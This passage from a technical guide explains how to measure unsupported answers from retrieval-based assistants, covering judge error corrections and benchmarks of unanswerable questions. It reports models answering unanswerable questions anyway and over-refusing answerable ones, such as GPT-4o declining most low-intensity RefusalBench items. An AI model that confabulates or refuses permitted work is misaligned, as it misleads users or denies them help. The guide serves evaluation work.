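where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If five answers give one limit and five give another, the entropy is 0.69. The more evenly the answers spread over different meanings, the higher the score.

The method needs enough runs for the disagreement to appear. If the assistant gives a wrong limit 10% of the time, ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one wrong answer. The method can also raise false alarms. For example, if the index contains both this year's policy and last year's, the assistant may alternate between two limits, each supported by a passage.

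Errors that the model repeats every time are a more serious problem. If the paragraph with the expiry date never reaches the model, it may answer "31 March" from training in all ten runs, with an entropy of 0. Ning and Li found 40 questions on which both answers agreed within each index but differed between the two indexes. For 35 of them, none of the four answers matched the reference. Asked when Rachel had her baby, the system gave 4 April 2002 twice with the small index and 16 May 2002 twice with the larger one. At least one date was presumably wrong, but two runs on either index would have shown no disagreement. (Some of the 35 may have been correct answers in a different form, since the matching was strict.)

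Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026) adapt uncertainty scores to retrieval systems in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their detector estimates whether a statement is faithful to the retrieved text and uses different uncertainty measures for faithful and unfaithful statements. It detected factual errors more accurately than existing methods. But it checks whether a statement is true, so it is meant to accept a correct expiry date even when the date is missing from the retrieved passages.

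## Errors made by human and automated judges, and how to correct for them

All the upper bounds for the policy assistant assume that its judge flags every unsupported answer, but no human or automated judge is that reliable. Missed errors make the assistant look better than it is, and false alarms make it look worse. Testers can estimate how often the judge makes each mistake by having people label some of the answers, and then correct the measured error rate. When errors are rare, though, the correction is often too imprecise to be of much use.

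### How often people and models agree

In the TREC 2024 evaluation, people and GPT-4o graded the same pairs of sentences and cited passages. On 22 of the 36 questions, the human judges graded without seeing GPT-4o's grade, and they agreed with it 56% of the time. On the other 14, Thakur and colleagues showed the human judges GPT-4o's grade before they chose their own, and agreement was 72%.

This table shows how often each grade came up when people worked from scratch.

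| Grade | Human judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

Two judges grading at random in these proportions would agree about 34% of the time, so 56% agreement is well above chance but far from reliable. If the human grades were correct, GPT-4o recognised only about 40% of the unsupported sentences (its sensitivity) and graded most of the rest as partly supported. Its specificity was about 93%. If partial support also counts as an error, sensitivity rises to about 73% and specificity falls to about 75%.

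But the human judges were often wrong. Thakur and colleagues had another person grade, from scratch, a random sample of 537 pairs on which the human judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. On the questions that the original judges had also graded from scratch, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the original human judge 31% of the time, and with neither 18% of the time. If the new judge was always right, and GPT-4o and the original judge were right whenever they agreed, then GPT-4o was right about 78% of the time overall and the original judge about 70%. These assumptions are generous, since GPT-4o and the original judge could have made the same mistake on pairs where they agreed, and the re-check left those pairs out.

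The human judges' mistakes were mostly careless. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and a human judge graded it as unsupported although the cited passage gave both ages as 19. Another judge graded a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles as fully supported although the passage did not mention him. Thakur and colleagues suspect that judges sometimes rely on what they already know about a topic. GPT-4o, by contrast, treated police and security specialists as the same thing, and it tended to grade a sentence as partially supported when the passage was on the right theme but contained none of the sentence's claims.

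Using a second model as a check may not help much, because models tend to make similar mistakes. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the 537 disputed pairs. Its Cohen's kappa with GPT-4o on the from-scratch questions was 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its kappa with the original human judges was −0.20. Some benchmarks, such as FACTS Grounding, use a panel of judge models, but a panel can't correct a mistake that most of its members share.

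### Anchoring

People who see a model's verdict before giving their own may shift their own towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring may explain the rise in agreement from 56% to 72%, but the two figures come from different questions, and the 14 questions with visible grades may have been easier. Seeing the model's grade can also help people judge correctly, for instance by making them reread a passage and find a sentence they had missed.

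The re-check included pairs on which people had seen GPT-4o's grade and still overruled it. The new judge agreed with GPT-4o on 52% of these pairs and with the person on 37%.

Anchoring is most harmful when human labels are used to measure an automated judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge misses six of 20 unsupported answers. Someone who labels the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts finds all 20, so the judge's measured sensitivity is 70%. Someone who sees the verdicts might wrongly accept three of the six answers that the judge missed. Only 17 answers would then be labeled unsupported, 14 of which the judge flagged, and its sensitivity would appear to be 82%. People should therefore label these answers before they see the judge's verdicts.

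### Similar rankings from different grades

Despite this disagreement, GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the 45 entries in much the same order. Thakur and colleagues measured the similarity with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It was above 0.79 for both precision and recall, so the judges agreed on the order of roughly nine in ten pairs of entries.

This is possible because each entry's score averages about 150 grades, so mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel. A judge that is equally lenient towards every system also leaves the order unchanged. If one system has 20% unsupported statements and another has 40%, a judge with 70% sensitivity and no false alarms will flag 14% and 28%, which preserves the order but understates both rates. The order can also be wrong if the systems are close or the judge is more lenient towards one of them.

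For TREC 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues compared NIST's human judges with a newer open model, GPT-OSS 120B, on 17 questions. The model gave a higher support score than the human judges to every entry that both graded, but the difference varied between entries. One entry ranked 17th on recall with the human judges, scoring 0.48, and sixth with the model, scoring 0.79. Upadhyay and colleagues call the model a reliable substitute for people at the level of whole entries. That seems fair for the overall ranking, but not for the score of a single system, which is what a company with one assistant needs.

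Two models can disagree just as widely. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) repaired 916 answers that a detector had flagged, using three methods: deleting unsupported claims, replacing them with source text where possible, or having a model rewrite them. Three judge models then read every version. The table gives the share of answers in which each judge found a hallucination.

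| Judge | Original | Deleted | Replaced | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the four versions the same way. But a team using Qwen would conclude that deletion removes hallucinations from nearly half of the answers, while a team using Gemma would conclude that it hardly works.

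The 916 original answers came from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which human annotators marked hallucinations, and the annotators found none in 176 of them. Gemma passed only seven of the 916, so it must have flagged at least 169 of those 176. Llama passed the most, but it must still have flagged at least 97. These cases were unusually difficult, since a detector had already wrongly flagged all 176, so the judges probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary answers.

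### What detector benchmarks measure

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested several detectors on a new benchmark, TRIVIA+. It contains answers from three models to questions about source texts of up to 94,000 characters, and 35% of the answers contain hallucinations. In training, individual human annotators were correct only about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were correct 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six labels per sentence.

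The best detector was a plain prompt to Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model. It caught 82% of the answers with hallucinations, and 60% of its flags were right, for an F1 of 0.69. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.52. These figures imply that it also flagged about 29% of the answers without hallucinations. On source texts longer than 5,000 characters, Claude's F1 fell to 0.62, and a small model trained specifically to detect hallucinations scored 0.50. Current models probably do better, but a company should check this on its own documents.

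The study's trained detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a benchmark for which researchers told a model to write wrong answers, but only 0.66 on TRIVIA+, whose errors occurred naturally. Testing a judge on invented errors can therefore make it look much better than it is.

Labels written by a model are also a poor standard. When Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues added three worked examples to Claude's prompt, its F1 was 0.69 against human labels but 0.93 against model-written labels. The model-written labels were 74.9% accurate, the same accuracy as the plain Claude judge, so they probably came from it. If so, the 0.93 mostly measures Claude's agreement with its own labels.

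### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose 1% of an assistant's answers are unsupported, and a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. The table shows how the judge would label 10,000 answers.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Supported | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 377 | 9,623 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 3.8% of the answers, although only 1% contain errors, and about a fifth of its flags are correct. False alarms outnumber real errors because supported answers are 99 times as common as unsupported ones.

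The share of flags that are right therefore depends on how common errors are, so a benchmark figure can be very misleading. About 81% of flags were right for the detector that selected the 916 answers for Mulakkayala and colleagues, but about 35% of the answers it checked contained hallucinations. Its sensitivity was 78.5% and its false-alarm rate was 10%. If those two rates stayed the same for an assistant that makes errors in 1% of its answers, only 7% of the flags would be right.

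This judge's raw flag rate is higher than the true share of unsupported answers when that share is below about 13%, and lower when it is above. For example, if 30% of answers were unsupported, the judge would flag only 26% of all answers. The leniency of the TREC judges therefore doesn't imply that a good assistant will have a low flag rate.

If the error rate is measured per answer, the judge's rates must also be measured per answer. Mulakkayala and colleagues used a separate model to check individual claims, and it wrongly flagged 27% of the claims that human annotators had accepted. Answers contained about nine claims each, so the checker flagged at least one claim in 83.5% of the clean answers. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. At the loosest setting tested, the checker wrongly flagged 19% of the good claims and caught 79% of the bad ones. At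 the strictest, it wrongly flagged 39% and caught 91%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 that also works for judges. Let p be the true error rate, s the judge's sensitivity and a its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share s of the unsupported answers and a share a of the supported ones, so the overall flag rate f is

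f = s × p + a × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (f − a) ÷ (s − a)

In the example, f is 3.77%, a is 3% and s is 80%, so p is 0.77 ÷ 77, or 1%, which is the true rate.

The formula needs accurate values for the judge's two rates, especially the false-alarm rate. If the testers put the false-alarm rate at 4% instead of 3%, they would calculate (3.77 − 4) ÷ (80 − 4), or −0.3%, which is impossible. If they put it at 2%, they would get 2.3%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 human-labeled supported answers.

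Testers estimate s and a from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of this set as well as of the test itself. They estimate the share of correct answers rather than the share of errors, so what they call sensitivity is specificity here, and the reverse. In the terms used here, the interval is approximately

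p ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f) ÷ n + p² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁ + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a) ÷ m₂) ÷ (s − a)

where n is the number of answers in the test, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of unsupported and supported answers in the calibration set. The three terms under the square root are the uncertainty in the flag rate, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. The full version first adds a few imaginary observations to each count, which prevents the interval from collapsing when a count is zero, and moves its centre slightly.

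Suppose the judge flags 377 of 10,000 answers. In the calibration set, it catches 80 of 100 unsupported answers and wrongly flags 6 of 200 supported ones. The full interval runs from 0% to 3.6%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because 200 supported answers are too few to measure it well. With 2,000 supported answers and the same rates, the interval shrinks to between 0% and 2.1%. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a fixed labelling budget, which in this example gives about ten supported answers for each unsupported one.

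The method was tested in simulations with true accuracies from 0% to 100% in five-point steps. Its interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while the interval around the raw score almost never did. However, the simulations included no error rates between 0% and 5%, where a good assistant's rate probably lies.

The people who label the calibration set could instead label a random sample of answers and estimate the error rate from that, without a judge. Lee and colleagues work out when using a judge improves on human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, a judge less than 85% accurate does not improve on human labels at any error rate. At an error rate of 1%, by their formula, the judge must be more than 99% accurate. They also tested seven current judge models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none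 was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone.

### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which doesn't estimate the judge's sensitivity or false-alarm rate. It measures how far the judge's overall flag rate is from the human error rate on the calibration set, and subtracts the difference:

p = flag rate in the test − (flag rate in the calibration set − human error rate in the calibration set)

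Suppose people label 500 random answers and find five unsupported (1.0%), while the judge flags 19 of the same answers (3.8%). The judge's flag rate is 2.8 percentage points too high on this sample, so the testers subtract 2.8 points from its 3.77% flag rate in the test and get 0.97%.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

p = human error rate in the calibration set + λ × (flag rate in the test − flag rate in the calibration set)

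Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone. The method uses the λ that gives the smallest variance.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples PPI always has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. They also showed that with two possible verdicts no standard method does better than PPI++. Using votes from Chatbot Arena and only about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison, they got 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true value but were too wide to be useful.

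Their formulas also apply to the example with a 1% error rate. This table gives the approximate standard error of each estimate when people label 500 random answers and the judge evaluates another 10,000.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.04 |
| PPI | 0.81 |
| PPI++ | 0.41 |

Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI both give worse estimates than using the human labels alone. PPI++ does slightly better than the human labels alone, but only because it gives the judge a weight of about 0.2. The 10,000 automated verdicts help less than 100 extra human labels would. They would help more if the judge raised fewer false alarms or if the assistant were less reliable.

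### When the calibration set differs from the test

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimator despite its higher variance, because it still works when errors are more common in the calibration set than in the test set. They often are, because a random sample of a good assistant's answers contains too few errors to measure the judge's sensitivity, so testers may add more on purpose.

Suppose half of the calibration answers are unsupported, but only 1% of the test answers are. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 3% flags 41.5% of the calibration answers, 8.5 points too few, and 3.77% of the test answers. PPI adds the 8.5 points to the 3.77% and estimates a rate of about 12%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 1%, because the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate don't depend on how many errors the testers include. Chen, Lu and colleagues assume that the calibration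 set is a random sample of the same answers, and leave other cases to future work. So the two papers don't contradict each other. PPI++ is better when the calibration set is a random sample, and Rogan-Gladen is safer when it contains extra errors.

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge behaves the same way on the calibration set and the set being evaluated. If that assumption fails, measuring the judge once and reusing the results for every new version of the assistant can produce large errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But with Mistral Large as the judge and one calibration set for both models, the corrected estimate was that Gemma was 33 points less accurate, with an interval from 19 to 49 points less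 accurate. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and the correction magnified the difference.

With separate calibration labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24 that still missed the true value. Separate labels also cost more. Sharing one set across models isn't a way around this, because Fiedler proves that PPI++ then becomes equivalent to Rogan-Gladen.

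He recommends that evaluators report Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, for each model they compare. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so small errors become large when J is low. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. A clear difference in J between models is a reason not to share calibration, but a small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two J values were not clearly different and the models were almost equally accurate, but Rogan-Gladen with shared calibration still gave Qwen a clear lead.

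A high J is also not enough when errors are rare. The judge in the example has a J of 0.77, but only a fifth of its flags are correct. A judge with a sensitivity of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has the same J, but 44% of its flags would be correct. For an assistant that rarely makes errors, the judge's false-alarm rate is more informative than its J.

The wording of one assistant's mistakes may also make them harder for a judge to spot than another's. In *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shen (2026) scored answers by how closely their sentences resembled the retrieved passages. On average, hallucinated answers from Llama-2 models scored lower than good ones, as expected, but hallucinated answers from GPT-4 scored higher than its good ones. One of these, about cleaning under a laptop's keys, got the maximum score because its wording was so close to the passages.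 This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 hallucinated in only 4.4% of its answers, and the test data probably contained about six such cases. Still, a judge calibrated on an old assistant could plausibly miss more of a better one's errors for this reason.

### Correcting the policy assistant's bound

The Rogan-Gladen estimate does not help the company because its judge flagged nothing. When f is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the sensitivity. The company can still correct the upper bound. If a share p of answers is unsupported, a judge with sensitivity s flags at least s × p of all answers, since false alarms only add to the total. Dividing an upper bound on the flag rate by s therefore gives an upper bound on the error rate.

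| Judge's sensitivity | Bound if all 300 answers are independent | Bound with a design effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99% | 2.95% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 70% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 7.4% |

A sensitivity of 70% is realistic, since Yu and colleagues' checker caught 71.8% of answers with hallucinations. At that sensitivity, and with the allowance for questions that share a document, the company's bound of about 3% becomes about 4.2%, or up to 420 unsupported answers among next year's 10,000.

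The lack of flags means that the company's judge must raise very few false alarms. A judge with a 3% false-alarm rate would be expected to flag about nine of 300 good answers. If its mistakes were independent, it would flag none in only about one in 9,000 such tests. The company's judge may be excellent, or it may be so lenient that it passes almost everything, in which case its sensitivity is probably low too.

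To estimate the judge's sensitivity, the company could give it 20 answers that people have confirmed to be unsupported. If it catches 14, its measured sensitivity is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%. Over that range, the bound on the assistant's error rate varies from 3.3% to 6.5%. To account for uncertainty in both the flag rate and the sensitivity, the company can divide the 97.5% upper bound on the flag rate, 3.6%, by the bottom of the sensitivity interval, which gives 7.9%. The chance that this combined bound is too low is at most 5%, because each of the two bounds used to calculate it is wrong at most 2.5% of the time. If the judge instead catches 70 of 100 known errors, the same calculation gives 6.0%.

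Finding 100 errors is hard when the assistant makes so few. The company could have people audit answers that the judge passed, but most of those will be supported. It could collect errors from an older version of the assistant, but those may be easier for the judge to catch. Or it could write unsupported answers itself, but the results on HaluEval suggest that invented errors can be much easier to detect than real ones. If the errors in the calibration set are easier to detect than the assistant's own, the company will overestimate the judge's sensitivity and the corrected bound will be too low.

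## Questions designed to provoke unsupported answers

Even with a well-measured judge, the company's bound covers only questions like the 300 in its test, which the policies presumably answer. Testers can also write questions that no policy covers, that misstate a rule or that leave out a detail that changes the answer. Such questions expose faults quickly. If the assistant gives unsupported answers to 20% of one kind of hard question, a test of 14 has a 95% chance of revealing at least one unsupported answer. At an error rate of 1%, the same chance requires 299 questions. But the failure rate on hard questions doesn't show how often ordinary users will get a bad answer.

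### Five kinds of hard question

| Kind | Question | Retrieved text | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is absent | What is the limit on taxi fares? | Staff can claim £30 a day for meals. | The passages give no limit for taxis. |
| The premise is false | How do I book my extra day off for my birthday? | The company gives no extra leave for birthdays. | There is no birthday leave. |
| Sources conflict | How many days can I carry over? | The holiday policy allows five days. The staff handbook allows ten. | The documents disagree, and each gives this figure. |
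| A near-identical document is present | What is the hotel limit for 2026? | The 2025 policy allows £120 a night. The 2026 policy allows £140. | £140, with a link to the 2026 policy. |
| A qualifier decides the answer | I joined in 2012. How many days can I carry over? | Staff can carry over five days, or ten if hired before 2015. | Ten days. |

Before using the taxi question, a tester has to search every policy, because the limit might be in a travel policy that calls taxis "ground transport". In a harder version of the qualifier question, the employee doesn't mention when they joined, and the assistant should give both limits or ask for the date.

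The right response to a false document depends on what the system is for. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, used a benchmark called RGB, which includes documents with factual errors. A model gets credit for detecting the error and giving the true answer. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, answered 96% of these questions correctly without any documents and 71% with the false ones. When restricted to facts extracted from the documents, it answered none correctly. That is total failure under RGB's scoring, but a policy assistant has to behave more like the restricted version, because its training gives it no basis for judging that the company's own policy is wrong.

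### When the wrong document looks right

Business documents often repeat each other almost word for word. Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that in regulatory filings, text similarity is often not enough to tell one document from another. Similarly, if a company's 2025 and 2026 expenses policies differ by a single number, their embeddings will be nearly the same, and the search may return the wrong year's policy.

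As with last year's holiday policy, checking whether the cited passage supports the answer can miss the mistake. A careful judge should flag "the limit for 2026 is £120" if the cited passage is about 2025, but many answers won't repeat the year. Checking the figure against an answer key isn't enough either. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) note in *FinRank* that a numerically correct answer about a company's filings can rest on the wrong evidence, for instance when two years share a figure. Testers should therefore record which document each answer ought to come from and compare it with the one cited.

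Seekr, an AI company, measured how much similar records matter at each stage. It put 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements to two models, both now old, under three conditions. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reported these accuracy figures:

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct statement only | 95.0% | 92.5% |
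| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| The results of a search across all statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The last row excludes questions the models declined to answer. The fall in that row is far too large to be due to chance, and most of it came from the search selecting the wrong record.

The drop between the first two rows is more interesting because the model had the right record both times, but the evidence for it is weak. Llama got eight fewer questions right and Qwen four fewer. If no question changed from wrong to right, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in eight, and eight would happen under 1% of the time. Both probabilities are higher if some questions improved. A Seekr employee wrote the study, so an independent repeat would be useful. A company can run the same three conditions on its own documents,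 which would also show whether to fix its search or its model.

### Graded flaws in RefusalBench

Hand-written questions vary in difficulty in ways that are hard to control. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, instead start from questions that models can already answer and introduce one flaw at a time into the question or the passage. They use six kinds of flaw:

- ambiguity, such as a "bat" that could be an animal or sports equipment
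- contradiction, such as two different figures for the same revenue
- missing information
- a false premise
- the wrong level of detail, such as a question about a city's average income when the passage gives two people's salaries
- a request for an opinion that the facts can't settle, such as which of two paintings is more beautiful when the passage gives only their dimensions

Each flaw comes in three intensities. The question can still be answered at low intensity but not at medium, and at high intensity the flaw is severe and often a logical paradox. In the holiday policy, a low-intensity contradiction might be a note that an earlier draft proposed ten days, which leaves the answer at five. A medium-intensity one might be a second clause, also in force, that sets the limit at ten.

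The benchmark has 176 instructions for making these changes, about ten for each combination of flaw and intensity. Four language models followed them, and a changed question entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. This rule was needed because, on the simpler of the two question sets, models approved 91.0% of their own changes and 82.1% of each other's. An expert then checked 180 questions from each set and accepted 93.1% and 88.3% of them, respectively, so even a perfect model would probably lose some points.

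The simpler set has 1,600 questions with one passage each, and the other has 1,506 questions with ten passages each. Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy on the simpler set, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% on the other. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest refusal accuracy there, at 47.4%.

In these scores, a refusal counts as correct only if the model also names the right kind of flaw, so some of the responses marked wrong were refusals. For example, models often gave "missing information" as the reason when the real problem was ambiguity, and got no credit, although a user would have been just as safe. The number of questions also overstates how much evidence there is. Each set comes from only 100 original questions, with about 16 versions of each in the simpler set. If results on versions of the same question have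 a correlation of 0.1, the 1,600 questions carry only as much information as 640 independent ones.

Because the models received their passages ready-made, the benchmark also can't show what happens when a search returns the wrong ones.

### Why answerable questions belong in the test

An assistant that refuses every question would get a perfect score on a test that contained only unanswerable questions and counted only confabulations, because it never makes an unsupported statement.

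GPT-4o came close to this in RefusalBench's simpler set. It failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the low-intensity questions, which it should have answered. Across models, those that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two rates.

The answerable questions, or controls, should look as much like the unanswerable ones as possible. If only the unanswerable questions sound odd, an assistant can do well by refusing anything odd. The company could pair the taxi question with one about meals that the same passage answers, or ask the taxi question twice, once with the limit in the passage and once without. It should then report both the share of unanswerable questions that got an unsupported answer and the share of answerable ones that the assistant refused.

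Some responses start as a refusal and end with a confabulation, such as "The policy gives no taxi limit, but fares are normally reimbursed in full." These should count as unsupported answers.

### An unanswerable step inside a chain

A flaw is harder to notice when it is only one step in a longer question. Suppose an employee asks how much birthday leave carries over into next year. The search returns the rules on carrying over holiday, and the assistant answers "five days", although the company doesn't offer birthday leave.

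Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, built 889 such questions. They started with short questions that have no good answer, because the answer is unknown, the premise is false or the question leaves out something essential. They then followed links between Wikipedia pages to add ordinary steps before or after the flaw, and had a model merge the steps into one question. The unanswerable step can be in three places:

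- At the start (216 questions). One question asks for the most valuable team in the league where Bo Jackson currently plays, but he retired from sport in the 1990s.
- In the middle (231 questions). One asks for the official language of the country that will host the 2050 edition of a competition that Eritrea first entered in Sydney. The competition is the Olympics, but nobody knows the 2050 host.
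- At the end (442 questions). One asks which country will host the 2050 edition of the competition that Cuba first entered in 1900.

Ten models answered every question, once from memory and once with up to eight searches of an old copy of Wikipedia. The prompt did not mention that they could decline to answer. This table shows how five of the models did with search. Newer versions have since replaced some of these five.

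| Model | Refused for the right reason | Answered anyway | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.0% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |

In the remaining cases, the model refused for a wrong or vague reason. Qwen3.5's 42.9% was the best result of all ten models.

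Qwen3.6-27B used all eight searches without giving a final response in more than half of its attempts, which may be why it seems the least prone to making things up. When it did respond, it answered anyway 58% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3.5 and 73% for GPT-5.4. A real product would have to show the user something when the searches ran out, and the results don't show what.

All ten models did best when the flaw was in the last step of the question. Qwen3.5 correctly refused 55.4% of those questions, compared with about 30% when the flaw came earlier. Xie and colleagues think a plausible continuation after the flawed step distracts the model from it.

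Nine of the ten models did worse with search. Without it, Kimi-K2.5 correctly objected that Bo Jackson no longer plays. After seven searches, it found that he was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated this as playing for them, and named the most valuable team in their league. Depending on the model, 20% to 67% of the correct refusals disappeared when search was available. Each model was asked each question only once per condition, and some of these refusals would probably have disappeared in a second run without search too. Others disappeared because the model ran out of searches. For most of the models, the overall decline is still too large to be due to chance.

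Models did worst on questions that left out essential information, correctly refusing between 1.2% and 11.6% of them. There were only 86 such questions, so each model correctly refused between one and ten, too few to show which model handles them best. Some of the expected refusals are also debatable. One question asks what criteria "we" had to meet to adopt the euro instead of the pound. Qwen3.5 interpreted "we" as Britain, pointed out that Britain never adopted the euro, and then listed the criteria. Xie and colleagues count this as a failure because the question doesn't identify "we", but many people would find the answer helpful.

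The benchmark has no answerable questions as controls. Qwen3.5's lead could therefore come from better identifying unanswerable questions, or just from rejecting more questions of any kind, including answerable ones.

### The 2024 test of legal research tools

The study by Magesh and colleagues is a useful example of how to interpret a test with many hard questions. Of its 202 queries, 80 were general legal research, 70 depended on a jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 had a false premise. The researchers graded every response by hand. A fourth person independently graded 48 of the responses and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time.

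| Tool, as of spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have similar hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI kept its rate down mostly by not answering. Excluding incomplete responses (refusals and correct answers without citations), about one in five of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

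Many of the errors involved a qualifier. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law and cited the state supreme court case that struck it down. Of the tool's hallucinations, 38% involved a source that didn't apply, for instance because it came from the wrong court or had been overruled. Only 6% came from agreeing with a user's mistake.

The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, even though these might seem the most likely to mislead them. This may be partly because a refusal counted as correct on these questions, and only these, if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources. Some premises were also rather easy to doubt. One was that a court had endorsed charging a pedestrian with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

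Twenty-two questions are too few to show much more than this. If a tool had made no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate for such questions would still be 12.7%. With two errors, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 29%. By the earlier formula for comparing systems, telling apart two tools with error rates of 10% and 33% would take about 46 questions per tool. The full set of 202 questions is large enough to show that Westlaw's tool hallucinated more often than Lexis+ AI on this mix of questions.

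The researchers first tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers and so lacked the cases needed for many of the questions. Thomson Reuters could object that this was the wrong product to test, but it had turned down three requests for access to its Westlaw tool, which does search case law. It granted access after the first results came out, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis released a second version of its product after the tests, so we can't tell from the results whether that version was better.

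A more general objection is that lawyers don't usually ask such difficult questions. Magesh and colleagues reply that they were testing vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, not estimating how often lawyers get a wrong answer. In their view, errors on any realistic questions are enough to refute that claim. They add that only the vendors know what lawyers ask, and that those questions change as people learn what the tools are good for.

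This is a good defence of the study's main conclusion, but a weaker defence of the abstract, which reports that the tools hallucinate "between 17% and 33% of the time". A reader could easily take that as the rate in everyday work, which the study didn't measure.

### From hard questions to everyday use

If the company knows what its staff ask, it can combine the results for each kind of question into an estimate for everyday use:

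Overall error rate = sum over all kinds of (share of real questions × error rate on that kind)

Suppose it keeps its original 300 questions as the ordinary ones, adds 150 hard ones, and has people check every answer to the new questions. It also sorts a sample of real questions from staff into the same categories.

| Kind of question | Asked | Unsupported answers | Error rate | Share of real questions | Contribution (points) |
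|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 300 | 0 | 0% | 83% | 0 |
| Answer absent | 60 | 12 | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| False premise | 30 | 3 | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Similar document or deciding qualifier | 60 | 6 | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |

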